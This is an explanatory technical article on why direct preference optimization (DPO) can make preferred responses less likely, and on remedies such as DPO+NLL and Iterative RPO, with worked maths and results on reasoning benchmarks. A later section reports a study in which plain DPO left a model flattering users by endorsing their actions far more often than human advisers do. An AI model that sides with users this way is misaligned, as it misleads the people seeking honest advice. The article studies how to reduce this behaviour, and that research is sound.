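# Keeping preferred responses likely in direct preference optimization

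## Why DPO can make preferred responses less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response that a human or machine judge preferred, and a rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model by trial and error to score well on it. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function on the language model's own probabilities.

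DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen response. It lowers the probability of the rejected response further, so the model still comes to favour the chosen one, but probability shifts from both to responses that no judge compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Many researchers have changed the DPO loss to prevent it. A likelihood anchor is any change of this kind.

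### The loss and its implicit reward

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. Gaining one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72, so losing five nats divides it by about 150.

DPO measures change against a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of (usually) the model from which training starts. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the log-ratio is the response's log-probability under the trained model $\pi$ minus its log-probability under the reference model:

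$$\rho(y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The implicit reward for a response $y$ is $\beta\rho(y)$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. $\rho(y)$ starts at zero and turns negative when the response becomes less likely.

The word "reward" comes from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model (a measure of how far the trained model's distribution has moved). For any reward function $r$, the best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

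$$r(x,y) = \beta\rho(y) + \beta\log Z(x),$$

so the implicit reward equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. DPO then borrows the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Call the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, with rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$. A judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number $t$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The subtraction cancels $Z(x)$. As the survey by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, points out, computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so the cancellation is what makes DPO practical. It also throws away the one term that tied the two rewards to an absolute level.

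What remains is the margin, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's, and a loss that depends on nothing else:

$$m = \beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)], \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

Adding the same number to both responses' log-ratios does not change the DPO loss. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about the preference decisions DPO learns, where the ratio can shift toward the preferred response while both responses lose probability.

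### Two states with the same loss

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model assigns a 100-token chosen response a log-probability of −100, an average of −1 nat per token. Training could bring the model to either of two states.

| | Start | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio (nats) | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Rejected log-ratio (nats) | 0 | −5 | −15 |
| Chosen implicit reward | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
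| Rejected implicit reward | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Margin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Chosen log-probability | −100 | −95 | −105 |

The loss is 0.313 in both states, but the chosen response has become about 150 times more likely than under the reference model in state A and about 150 times less likely in state B. The difference looks small per token. The typical (geometric mean) token probability starts at 0.37 and becomes 0.39 in state A and 0.35 in state B.

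State B is close to what happens in practice. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on 5,000 pairs from a public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats on average, and that of the rejected responses fell by 26.35.

### Why the chosen response falls, and why β does not cure it

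For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term is a direction in the model's parameter space. The factor in front of it is positive, 0.027 in both state A and state B, and is the only place β appears. So changing β changes the length of the step for this pair but not its direction.

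β still affects training. A margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 nats between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, but only 2 nats at β = 0.5. With a larger β, the loss therefore flattens sooner, and the model moves less in whichever direction it was already moving. β also changes how much each pair in a batch counts relative to the others. But the two states have the same loss as each other at any β. At β = 0.5, for example, both have a margin of 5 and a loss of about 0.007.

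The bracket does push the chosen response up, so it may seem strange that the response goes down. The reason is that the two responses share parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of one small step. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities and $C$ for the step size times $\beta\sigma(-m)$. Then, approximately,

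$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) \approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w,g_l\rangle), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x) \approx C\,(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2).$$

Suppose $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the log-probability of the chosen response then changes by −1 and that of the rejected response by −4, so the margin grows even though both responses become less likely. The chosen response becomes more likely only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. This condition doesn't depend on β, which is part of $C$. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often larger than the chosen one, in which case both responses can become less likely. They also observed that both can become more likely when the chosen gradient is larger.

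Large inner products come from pairs of responses that the model represents similarly. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with a score called CHES, the inner product of the two responses' summed internal representations minus the squared length of the chosen response's summed representation. It has the same form as the condition above, with representations in place of gradients. When they trained models on sets of 512 pairs selected by score, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell most in the high-scoring sets and rose in the low-scoring ones. The number of edits separating the two texts, which had been suggested earlier as a predictor, was a very weak one.

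A second asymmetry comes from the logarithm. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the chosen log-ratio has a ceiling, but the rejected log-ratio has no floor. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the loss for reference probabilities of 0.4 (chosen) and 0.1 (rejected). The chosen response can then gain at most 0.92 nats, and the loss is lowest wherever the rejected probability is near zero, whatever the chosen probability is. In the 100-token example, the ceiling is 100 nats away and hardly limits the chosen response, so the shared parameters probably matter more for long responses. In both cases, the rejected log-probability tends to change more than the chosen one. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes DPO as gradually losing its ability to steer the chosen response until it merely suppresses the rejected one.

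### Whether the fall matters

DPO's tendency to make preferred responses less likely is well documented. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, cite eleven papers that report it, including the one on Iterative RPO, a method for reasoning tasks. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs (passes through the data) on preferences between summaries. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch.

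Some drop in the likelihood of preferred responses is expected when the reference model has already been fine-tuned on them. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average implicit reward, taken over responses drawn from the reference model, equals −β times the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model. This average is zero at the start of training and negative once the model changes. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses are roughly what it produces, and their average implicit reward has to drop. In the paper's experiment, the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined with that fine-tuning step, while those of preferred responses stayed above zero without it. The identity does not determine how far the average falls or which responses become more likely.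 It also cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw displacement in models that had skipped the fine-tuning step.

A fall in a preferred response's probability matters only if the responses that gain probability are worse. A response with log-probability −100 has a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$, so the model was never going to write that exact text anyway. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain are about as good, and catastrophic when they are much less preferable, for instance opposite in meaning. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses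 in the pair were refusals, so training had made refusals in general less likely. Adding a supervised term on chosen responses prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest (length-adjusted) CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did.

This is a narrow case with unusually similar pairs, and Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found that some displacement can even help. They trained Cohere's 7B and 35B models with several losses and used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of other companies' models. Results were best at middling likelihoods of the chosen response. A slight fall in likelihood made outputs more varied and raised the win probability, but a large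 fall made results worse. Models with higher chosen likelihood did better on factual questions.

The amount of training seems to matter a good deal. In the summary experiment by Pipano and colleagues, DPO's win rate against the untrained model was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With their own loss, SquaredPO, which reduced the fall in the probability of preferred responses, the win rate stayed near 51% throughout. That is barely better than the untrained model, and after one epoch the two methods were almost level on standard benchmarks.

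A model can lose accuracy even when DPO training keeps the chosen responses about as likely as before. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4B model with DPO plus a supervised term on the chosen response. The chosen responses' rewards stayed roughly flat, and over 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. Accuracy fell by 30 points on one of three tasks, choosing a category label for a query. Yuan did not train a version without the supervised term, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

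### What the remedies act on

Capping the margin does not distinguish state A from state B. IPO, a variant of DPO, penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target, so it gives both states the same value because their margins are equal. IPO can still limit the drop in likelihood, since it stops increasing the margin at the target. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 0.95 nats under IPO and 11.90 under DPO. A likelihood anchor has to depend on a quantity other than the margin, and the proposals differ in which quantity they use.

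The most direct choice is to add the chosen response's negative log-likelihood, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, to the DPO loss with a weight α, as DPO+NLL does. Summed over tokens, this term is 95 in state A and 105 in state B, so even α = 0.01 adds a difference of 0.1 between their losses. Unlike β, the term can also change the direction of the step. In the toy case above, with the margin at 1, any α above about 0.007 makes the chosen response more likely. Iterative RPO uses this loss, and Regularized Preference Optimization derives it from pessimism, which means assuming the least favourable reward that still fits the data. The term has to be applied during preference training. When Mouiche and Bahi only extended the supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 12.20 nats, no better than without the extension.

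DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. The penalty is zero in state A, where the preferred response's log-ratio is positive. In state B, where its log-probability is 5 nats below the reference, the penalty grows with that gap.

Other methods weaken the rejected response's influence and leave the chosen response's term unchanged. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of one half, the effective margin is 0.75 in state A and 0.25 in state B, so state B has the higher loss. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO mixes the reference model into the rejected response's probability, so driving that probability to zero reduces the loss by only a limited amount. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO shrinks the rejected term only once the rejected response is improbable.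 In their small-model test, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by about 1.2 nats under Gate-DPO but fell by 10.60 nats under DPO-Shift, so a lower loss in state A does not guarantee that training reaches it.

The remaining group restores the dependence on the level of both rewards that was lost when $Z(x)$ cancelled. The two implicit rewards sum to 0 in state A and to −2 in state B. Cal-DPO sets a target for each reward, and C2-DPO penalises drift in them. SquaredPO replaces the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with another measure, which in effect gives each response its own β that increases as the response becomes less likely. The likelihood of chosen responses still fell with SquaredPO, but by less than with DPO.

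## A likelihood term for reasoning: Iterative RPO

Displacement probably does the most harm on tasks with few right answers, such as maths problems, because any probability a correct solution loses is likely to go to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic on such tasks.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) worked on tasks of this kind in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Their method, Iterative RPO, trains a model on its own attempts at problems with known answers, using the DPO loss plus a likelihood term on the correct attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, four rounds of training raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat from 55.6% to 81.6%.

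### The loss

For one pair, the DPO+NLL loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \log(1+e^{-m}) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, counting both the reasoning and the final answer. The second term is α times the average negative log-probability per token. Pang and colleagues tried four values of α between 0.25 and 2 and settled on 1. On GSM8K they set β to 0.1.

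In the 100-token example from the previous section, the average negative log-probability per token is 0.95 in state A and 1.05 in state B. With α = 1, the loss is 0.313 + 0.95 = 1.263 in state A and 0.313 + 1.05 = 1.363 in state B, whereas the DPO loss was 0.313 in both.

A difference of 0.1 is fairly small. A model in state B can match state A's total loss by lowering the rejected response's log-probability by another 4.4 nats while keeping the chosen response's unchanged. This raises the margin from 1 to about 1.44 and reduces the DPO term by 0.1. So the DPO+NLL loss penalizes a fall in the chosen response's probability, but a larger margin can still offset that penalty.

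Similar terms had appeared a few months earlier. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) added one to a DPO-style loss for machine translation, and *ORPO* (2024) combined the supervised loss on the chosen response with a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected response. Unlike Iterative RPO, neither loss uses a reference model.

### The training loop

Each round starts with the current model and a fixed set of problems. On GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems, the model writes 30 solutions to each one. A solution is a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. A program marks a solution correct if its final answer is right, without checking the reasoning. It then forms ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Removing problems with no incorrect solutions and examples that are too long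 leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO+NLL loss, and the updated model writes the solutions for the next round.

The reference model is the model from the start of the round, so every log-ratio returns to zero when a new round begins, and the margin measures only what has changed since then.

The model wrote nearly all the chosen solutions itself, so they are fairly likely from the start. GSM8K is a partial exception because Pang and colleagues add the dataset's human-written solution to each problem's correct set, in case the model fails to solve the problem in any of its 30 attempts.

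As the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes to learn from. Pang and colleagues made the sampling more random in later rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs still shrank from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third.

### What the term added to accuracy

Pang and colleagues ran the method on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MATH, a set of competition problems that the starting model mostly failed. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly in one attempt.

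| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO+NLL, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO+NLL, two rounds | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| DPO+NLL, three rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| DPO+NLL, four rounds | 81.6 | – | – |

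The first round is the fairest test of the likelihood term because DPO and DPO+NLL trained on the same pairs. Adding the term raised GSM8K accuracy by 11.3 points. Plain DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone, even though DPO also learned from the incorrect ones. It also did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's human-written solutions, which reached 63.5%. Combining the two losses beat using either alone by a wide margin.

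Supervised fine-tuning before DPO did not help on GSM8K, and on MATH it left the model worse than it started. This agrees with Mouiche and Bahi's finding that extra supervised training before DPO does not prevent displacement. Once the likelihood term was added to the loss (DPO+NLL), GSM8K accuracy reached 73.1% with or without the supervised step.

On MATH, adding the likelihood term also clearly improved DPO, from 12.4% to 17.7% for DPO+NLL. But supervised fine-tuning alone reached 16.8%. With 5,000 test problems, the sampling error on a difference between two such scores is about 0.8 points, roughly the gap between supervised fine-tuning and DPO+NLL. It is therefore much less certain that the DPO part added anything to supervised fine-tuning in that first round.

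On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO already worked well, and the likelihood term raised accuracy by only 2 points, from 82.8% to 84.8%. This gain could be due to chance, since the test set has 1,172 questions and the sampling error on the difference is about 1.5 points, or probably somewhat less because both models answered the same questions. Pang and colleagues call the term crucial, which fits the results on GSM8K and MATH better than those on ARC-Challenge.

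ARC-Challenge also shows a risk of sorting solutions by final answer. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so some "correct" solutions contain bad reasoning, and the likelihood term trains the model to reproduce it. Accuracy still rose, so the noise can't have been too harmful there.

Much of the final improvement came from repeating the loop. To check whether the extra rounds helped only by supplying more data, Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in the first round. This raised GSM8K accuracy to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. The gains shrank quickly, and the fourth round added only half a point. *TELLER* (2026), which presents a method for matching table entries to a knowledge base, offers the explanation that repetition solves the problem of stale rejected responses, while the likelihood term solves the separate problem of falling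 likelihood.

The 11.3 points gained in the first round are good evidence for the likelihood term. The further 8.5 points from later rounds show only that repeating the whole recipe helps, because the table has no results for several rounds of plain DPO or supervised fine-tuning. Repeated DPO might also have gained from fresh pairs.

### What happened to the probabilities

Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions during the first round. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO, especially when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning on them. Under DPO+NLL, the chosen solutions became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The gap between the two kept growing under both losses, as the DPO term requires.

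Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the likelihood of rejected solutions almost as much as that of chosen ones, which makes sense because right and wrong solutions to the same problem often share much of their text. This may also explain why supervised fine-tuning lagged so far behind DPO+NLL on GSM8K, since the DPO term trains the model against wrong solutions.

The curves for MATH and ARC-Challenge fit the displacement explanation less well. On both, the log-probability of the chosen solutions barely rose under DPO, but it does not seem to have fallen overall. DPO still gained nothing on MATH, so a fall in the average chosen likelihood cannot fully explain its failure there, although the average could hide falls on particular problems. The likelihood term may also have helped on MATH mainly by adding ordinary supervised training on correct solutions, which gained 4.3 points by itself.

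### How strongly the term pulls

The gradient of the loss shows how much of each update comes from each part. Training pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected log-probability down with these weights:

$$\text{chosen: } \beta\sigma(-m)+\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}, \qquad \text{rejected: } \beta\sigma(-m).$$

As the margin $m$ grows, the DPO weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$ shrinks toward zero, while the likelihood weight for a given response stays the same. Training is therefore close to plain supervised fine-tuning on easy pairs, whose margin is already large, and mostly DPO on hard pairs.

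Cho and colleagues argue that the likelihood term takes over completely at common settings. They write the loss without dividing by length, so the chosen response's weight is $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO part is at most 0.1, so the likelihood part is at least ten times as large. They conclude that DPO+NLL tends to pull the model away from the reference model, which DPO is supposed to prevent.

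Their arithmetic is right for the loss as they write it, but it doesn't apply to the loss that Pang and colleagues used. If the chosen response has 200 tokens, dividing by length reduces the likelihood term's weight from 1 to 0.005, while the DPO term's weight is at most 0.1. The next table compares the two versions for a response of this length, with α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Margin | DPO weight | Likelihood weight relative to DPO weight, undivided | The same, divided by 200 tokens |
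|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 20 times | 0.10 times |
| 1 | 0.027 | 37 times | 0.19 times |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 211 times | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 1,494 times | 7.5 times |

At the start of training, the undivided term is 20 times as strong as DPO, and the divided term is a tenth as strong. The divided term becomes stronger than DPO only when the margin reaches about 2.9, which at β = 0.1 means the gap between the two log-ratios has widened by 29 nats.

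A small weight on the likelihood term can have much more effect when responses are long, which may explain why a weight of 0.005 made such a difference to accuracy on GSM8K. Cho and colleagues mapped the undivided loss for several values of α, and at 0.01 and 0.1 it behaved much like plain DPO, but the chosen response in those maps can gain less than one nat. The log-probability of a 200-token solution might rise from −100 to −80, a gain of 20 nats, which lowers the divided term by 0.1.

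The difference between the two versions is easy to miss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the Iterative RPO loss without the division, then gives example code for the open-source training library TRL with α = 1 and β = 0.1. Cho and colleagues used TRL with the same two values. Libraries usually average a supervised loss over tokens. If TRL does so here, their experiments used the small weight even though their formula has the large one. It helps to check whether the code divides by length before copying α from a paper.

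*TELLER* divides the log-probabilities inside the margin by response length, which makes the DPO weight on the chosen response $\beta\sigma(-m)/|y_w|$. If the likelihood term is also averaged over tokens, the length cancels when the two weights are compared. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood term would outweigh the DPO term at least tenfold.

### Why the chosen response can still fall

Razin and colleagues proved two results about changes of this kind. They considered a dataset with a single pair and gradient flow, an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps. Under DPO alone, the one-step formula from the previous section becomes a rate of change for the chosen log-probability:

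$$E = \beta\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big).$$

Their first proposition concerns a supervised term with weight λ, which corresponds to $\alpha/|y_w|$ in Iterative RPO. The rate becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) = E + \lambda\|g_w\|^2.$$

Their second proposition covers losses that keep the margin form but multiply the chosen log-probability by $\lambda^+$ and the rejected one by $\lambda^-$. The rate is then $\rho E+\gamma\|g_w\|^2$, where $\rho$ is positive and $\gamma$ is positive whenever $\lambda^+$ is larger than $\lambda^-$. Under mild conditions, both propositions hold for any loss that depends on the difference between the two log-probabilities, with $E$ defined accordingly.

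Both changes push up the likelihood of the chosen response, but neither guarantees that it rises, because E can be negative and larger in magnitude than the push. E is negative when the two gradients overlap too much. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues traced this to the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. If the vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens point in similar directions, pushing down the rejected token's likelihood also pushes down the chosen token's.

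In the toy pair from the previous section, $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and the inner product is 5. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, α = 1, β = 0.1 and, for simplicity, the gradients stay fixed. At a margin of 0, E is 0.05 × (4 − 5) = −0.05 and the likelihood term adds 0.005 × 4 = 0.02, so the chosen response still becomes less likely, but more slowly than under DPO. As the margin grows, E shrinks toward 0 while the likelihood term stays the same, so the chosen response starts to become more likely once the margin passes about 1.4. If the likelihood term weren't divided by the response's length, it would add 4 instead of 0.02, and the chosen response would become more likely from the first step.

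Weighting the chosen response more heavily makes it more likely in the toy pair only if $\lambda^+$ is more than 1.25 times $\lambda^-$. This threshold doesn't depend on the margin, because both parts of the rate contain the same shrinking factor. A fixed ratio that is too low at the start therefore stays too low, and with a ratio of 1.2 the chosen response would keep becoming less likely for as long as training continued. A constant likelihood term, by contrast, eventually makes the chosen response more likely on any single pair whose margin keeps growing.

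A likelihood term can also make the rejected response more likely. Yuan and colleagues worked out the general conditions for the two log-probabilities to move in the intended directions, and making one condition easier to meet makes the other harder. A larger weight on the chosen response helps raise its log-probability, but because the gradients overlap, it also raises the rejected response's. In the toy pair, the rejected response stops falling and starts to rise at a margin of about 2.7, and the margin stops growing at about 4.1. The exact numbers mean little because real gradients change during training, but the curves from Pang and colleagues' supervised baseline show the same effect, as the rejected solutions become more likely along with the chosen ones.

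Razin and colleagues extended their analysis of the original loss to several pairs with one-token responses. With more than one pair, a chosen response can also become less likely because another pair has it as the rejected response. Even if the two pairs don't contradict each other, the other pair can lower its probability by making its own chosen response more likely. The propositions about the likelihood term leave out these interactions. They also describe how the probability changes at only one moment and one setting of the model's parameters, so they do not prove that the chosen response will be more likely at the end of a DPO+NLL run than at the end of a DPO run.

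Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preferences between summaries with four losses that explicitly push up the probability of the chosen response, including contrastive preference optimization. The chosen log-probability rose consistently under all four, while it tended to fall under DPO. So it usually rises with these losses in practice, at least with reasonable loss weights, though the theory doesn't guarantee it.

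### When the chosen text comes from elsewhere

In Iterative RPO, the model from the previous round writes nearly all of the responses, so the chosen and rejected solutions both start with reasonably high probability. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the likelihood term is necessary when the responses come from other models. They also leave open how well the method would work on general instruction-following, where there is often no clear best answer.

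A more recent experiment is indirectly relevant to both points. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, used the Iterative RPO loss, with the division by length, to make models less likely to side with users who ask for personal advice. Qwen3-8B, the model they trained, wrote the candidate responses itself, but often under special prompts, some of which told it to respond from the perspective of another person in the user's story. The chosen responses were the ones that every simulated person in the story, including the user, found acceptable.

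They kept β at 0.1 and varied α, aiming to match how often human advisers endorse what the user did, which is 52.7% of the time among human responses that take a clear position.

| α | Responses endorsing the user's action, of those taking a clear position | Responses that speak as a character in the user's story |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
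| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |

Plain DPO left the model endorsing users far more often than people do, and α = 0.5 brought it close to the human rate. Larger values mostly pushed it below that rate. They also made the model more likely to answer as if it were someone in the story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training objective causes this. This is probably because the likelihood term trains the model to reproduce everything in the chosen text, including the voice that the special prompts induced. DPO responds only to differences between the chosen and rejected responses, so it does less to make the model copy a voice that both share.

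Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduced the problem with one more round of training on the same loss at α = 0.5, using responses in an assistant's voice as the chosen ones and responses in a character's voice as the rejected ones. The share of responses in a character's voice fell from 3.4% to 0.6% on general advice questions, and from 26.7% to 4.9% on statements of intent to cause harm.

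## The likelihood term in a maths agent, Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

Pang and colleagues started from a general chat model with no special training in maths. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) used a likelihood term to train a model that had already trained on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, and its accuracy fell. The term helped when they started from a barely trained version of the same model. Meta and NVIDIA used such a term the same year in the much larger Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 340B, but neither company reported the term's effect separately.

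### The maths agent

The agent is Google's Gemma-1.1-it-7B, trained to solve problems by writing Python. It writes reasoning and code, an interpreter runs the code and returns the output, and the model continues from there for up to six turns. The model first went through three epochs of supervised fine-tuning on about 510,000 solutions written by a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B.

Three rounds of DPO followed. In each round, the current model made 20 attempts at each of about 20,000 problems, and the previous round's model made 10. A program sorted the attempts into correct and wrong by their final answers, then paired one random correct attempt with one random wrong one for each problem. The loss was DPO with β = 0.1, except that it skipped the text the interpreter returned, because the model had not written it. Each round also updated the reference model, as in Iterative RPO.

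Xiong and colleagues then added the likelihood term. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Supervised training first | Preference training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three epochs | None | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Three epochs | DPO, three rounds | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Three epochs | DPO+NLL, three rounds | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps | None | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| 100 steps | DPO, one round | 57.8 | 27.9 |
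| 100 steps | DPO+NLL, one round | 61.0 | 30.1 |

These differences are small. For the three-epoch model, the sampling error on a difference is about 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MATH, so neither drop would be convincing alone. The gains after 100 steps are slightly more reliable, especially on MATH. Each score also appears to come from one training run of one 7B model. Xiong and colleagues trained three other models with DPO but report the likelihood ablation only for this one, and they don't give the term's weight. A weight that was too large could have caused the drops.

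Still, the result shows that the term does not always help reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the two halves of the table differ in both the number of rounds and the amount of supervised training.

### Higher likelihood, lower accuracy

At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probabilities (smoothed over recent steps) were as follows.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
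|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −166 | −350 | 184 |
| DPO+NLL | −126 | −222 | 96 |

With the term, the chosen responses were 40 nats more likely, as its designers intended. But the rejected responses were 128 nats more likely, and the model was less accurate than the one trained without the term. The overlap between the two gradients, described in the previous section, would produce this pattern.

The comparison is loose because by the third round each run trains on its own samples, so the two averages cover different texts. Xiong and colleagues also don't give the values at the start of the round, so it's unclear how much of a fall −166 is.

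### Was the starting model undertrained?

Their first explanation is underfitting. The likelihood term is supervised training on correct solutions, so a model that has had little such training benefits more from it. The 100-step model started at 50.8% on GSM8K, close to the 55.6% at which Pang and colleagues' Llama-2-70B-Chat started, and both improved with the term.

Another of their measurements makes this plausible. When they gave each model more than 16 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, scores were about the same before and after DPO. Preference training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The chosen solutions come from the model itself, so a well-trained model probably has little left to learn by imitating them.

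Other evidence fits less well. Pang and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning before preference training, and the likelihood term still made a difference of almost 13 points on GSM8K. Their supervised step used far less data than three epochs on 510,000 solutions, so perhaps the model was still undertrained. Undertraining is a less likely explanation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned extensively. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO lowered that model's average score on seven general benchmarks by 3.25 points, while DPO with a supervised term raised it by 0.53. The term didn't help on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, DPO raised the score by 6.43 points and the combined loss lowered it by 1.65.

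In both of those cases plain DPO was doing damage that the term could repair, whereas in the agent's three-epoch run plain DPO was working well. This difference doesn't explain why the term added 3 points on GSM8K in the 100-step run, because plain DPO was working there too and had already added 7. Underfitting remains the better explanation for that gain.

The effect of adding a likelihood term also depends on the benchmark. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, tested an added supervised loss. Scores fell on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, but improved substantially on GSM8K.

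### Did the term reduce variety?

As a second explanation, Xiong and colleagues argue that the likelihood term worsens a loss of variety in the training data from round to round. Each round's data come from the models that earlier rounds produced. If training concentrates probability on solutions the model already tends to write, the next batch is less varied and the model can learn less from it. Even without the term, variety fell as the share of correct attempts rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last.

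The timing supports them. With the term, the best model came from the second round. By then, plain DPO had reached 82.5% on GSM8K and 49.7% on MATH. If the 81.7% and 49.5% in the table belong to that second-round model, as seems likely, the term had lowered the scores by 0.8 and 0.2 points, which is well within the noise. Most of the final deficit comes from the third round, which improved plain DPO by another 1.4 and 1.5 points but didn't improve DPO+NLL.

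Two other ablations stalled similarly. When all 30 attempts came from the current model, MATH accuracy stopped improving in the third round, and the final scores were 83.1% and 49.5%. With β = 0.01, which lets the model move further from its reference, the first round's gain was larger but later gains shrank, and the final scores were 81.7% and 50.1%.

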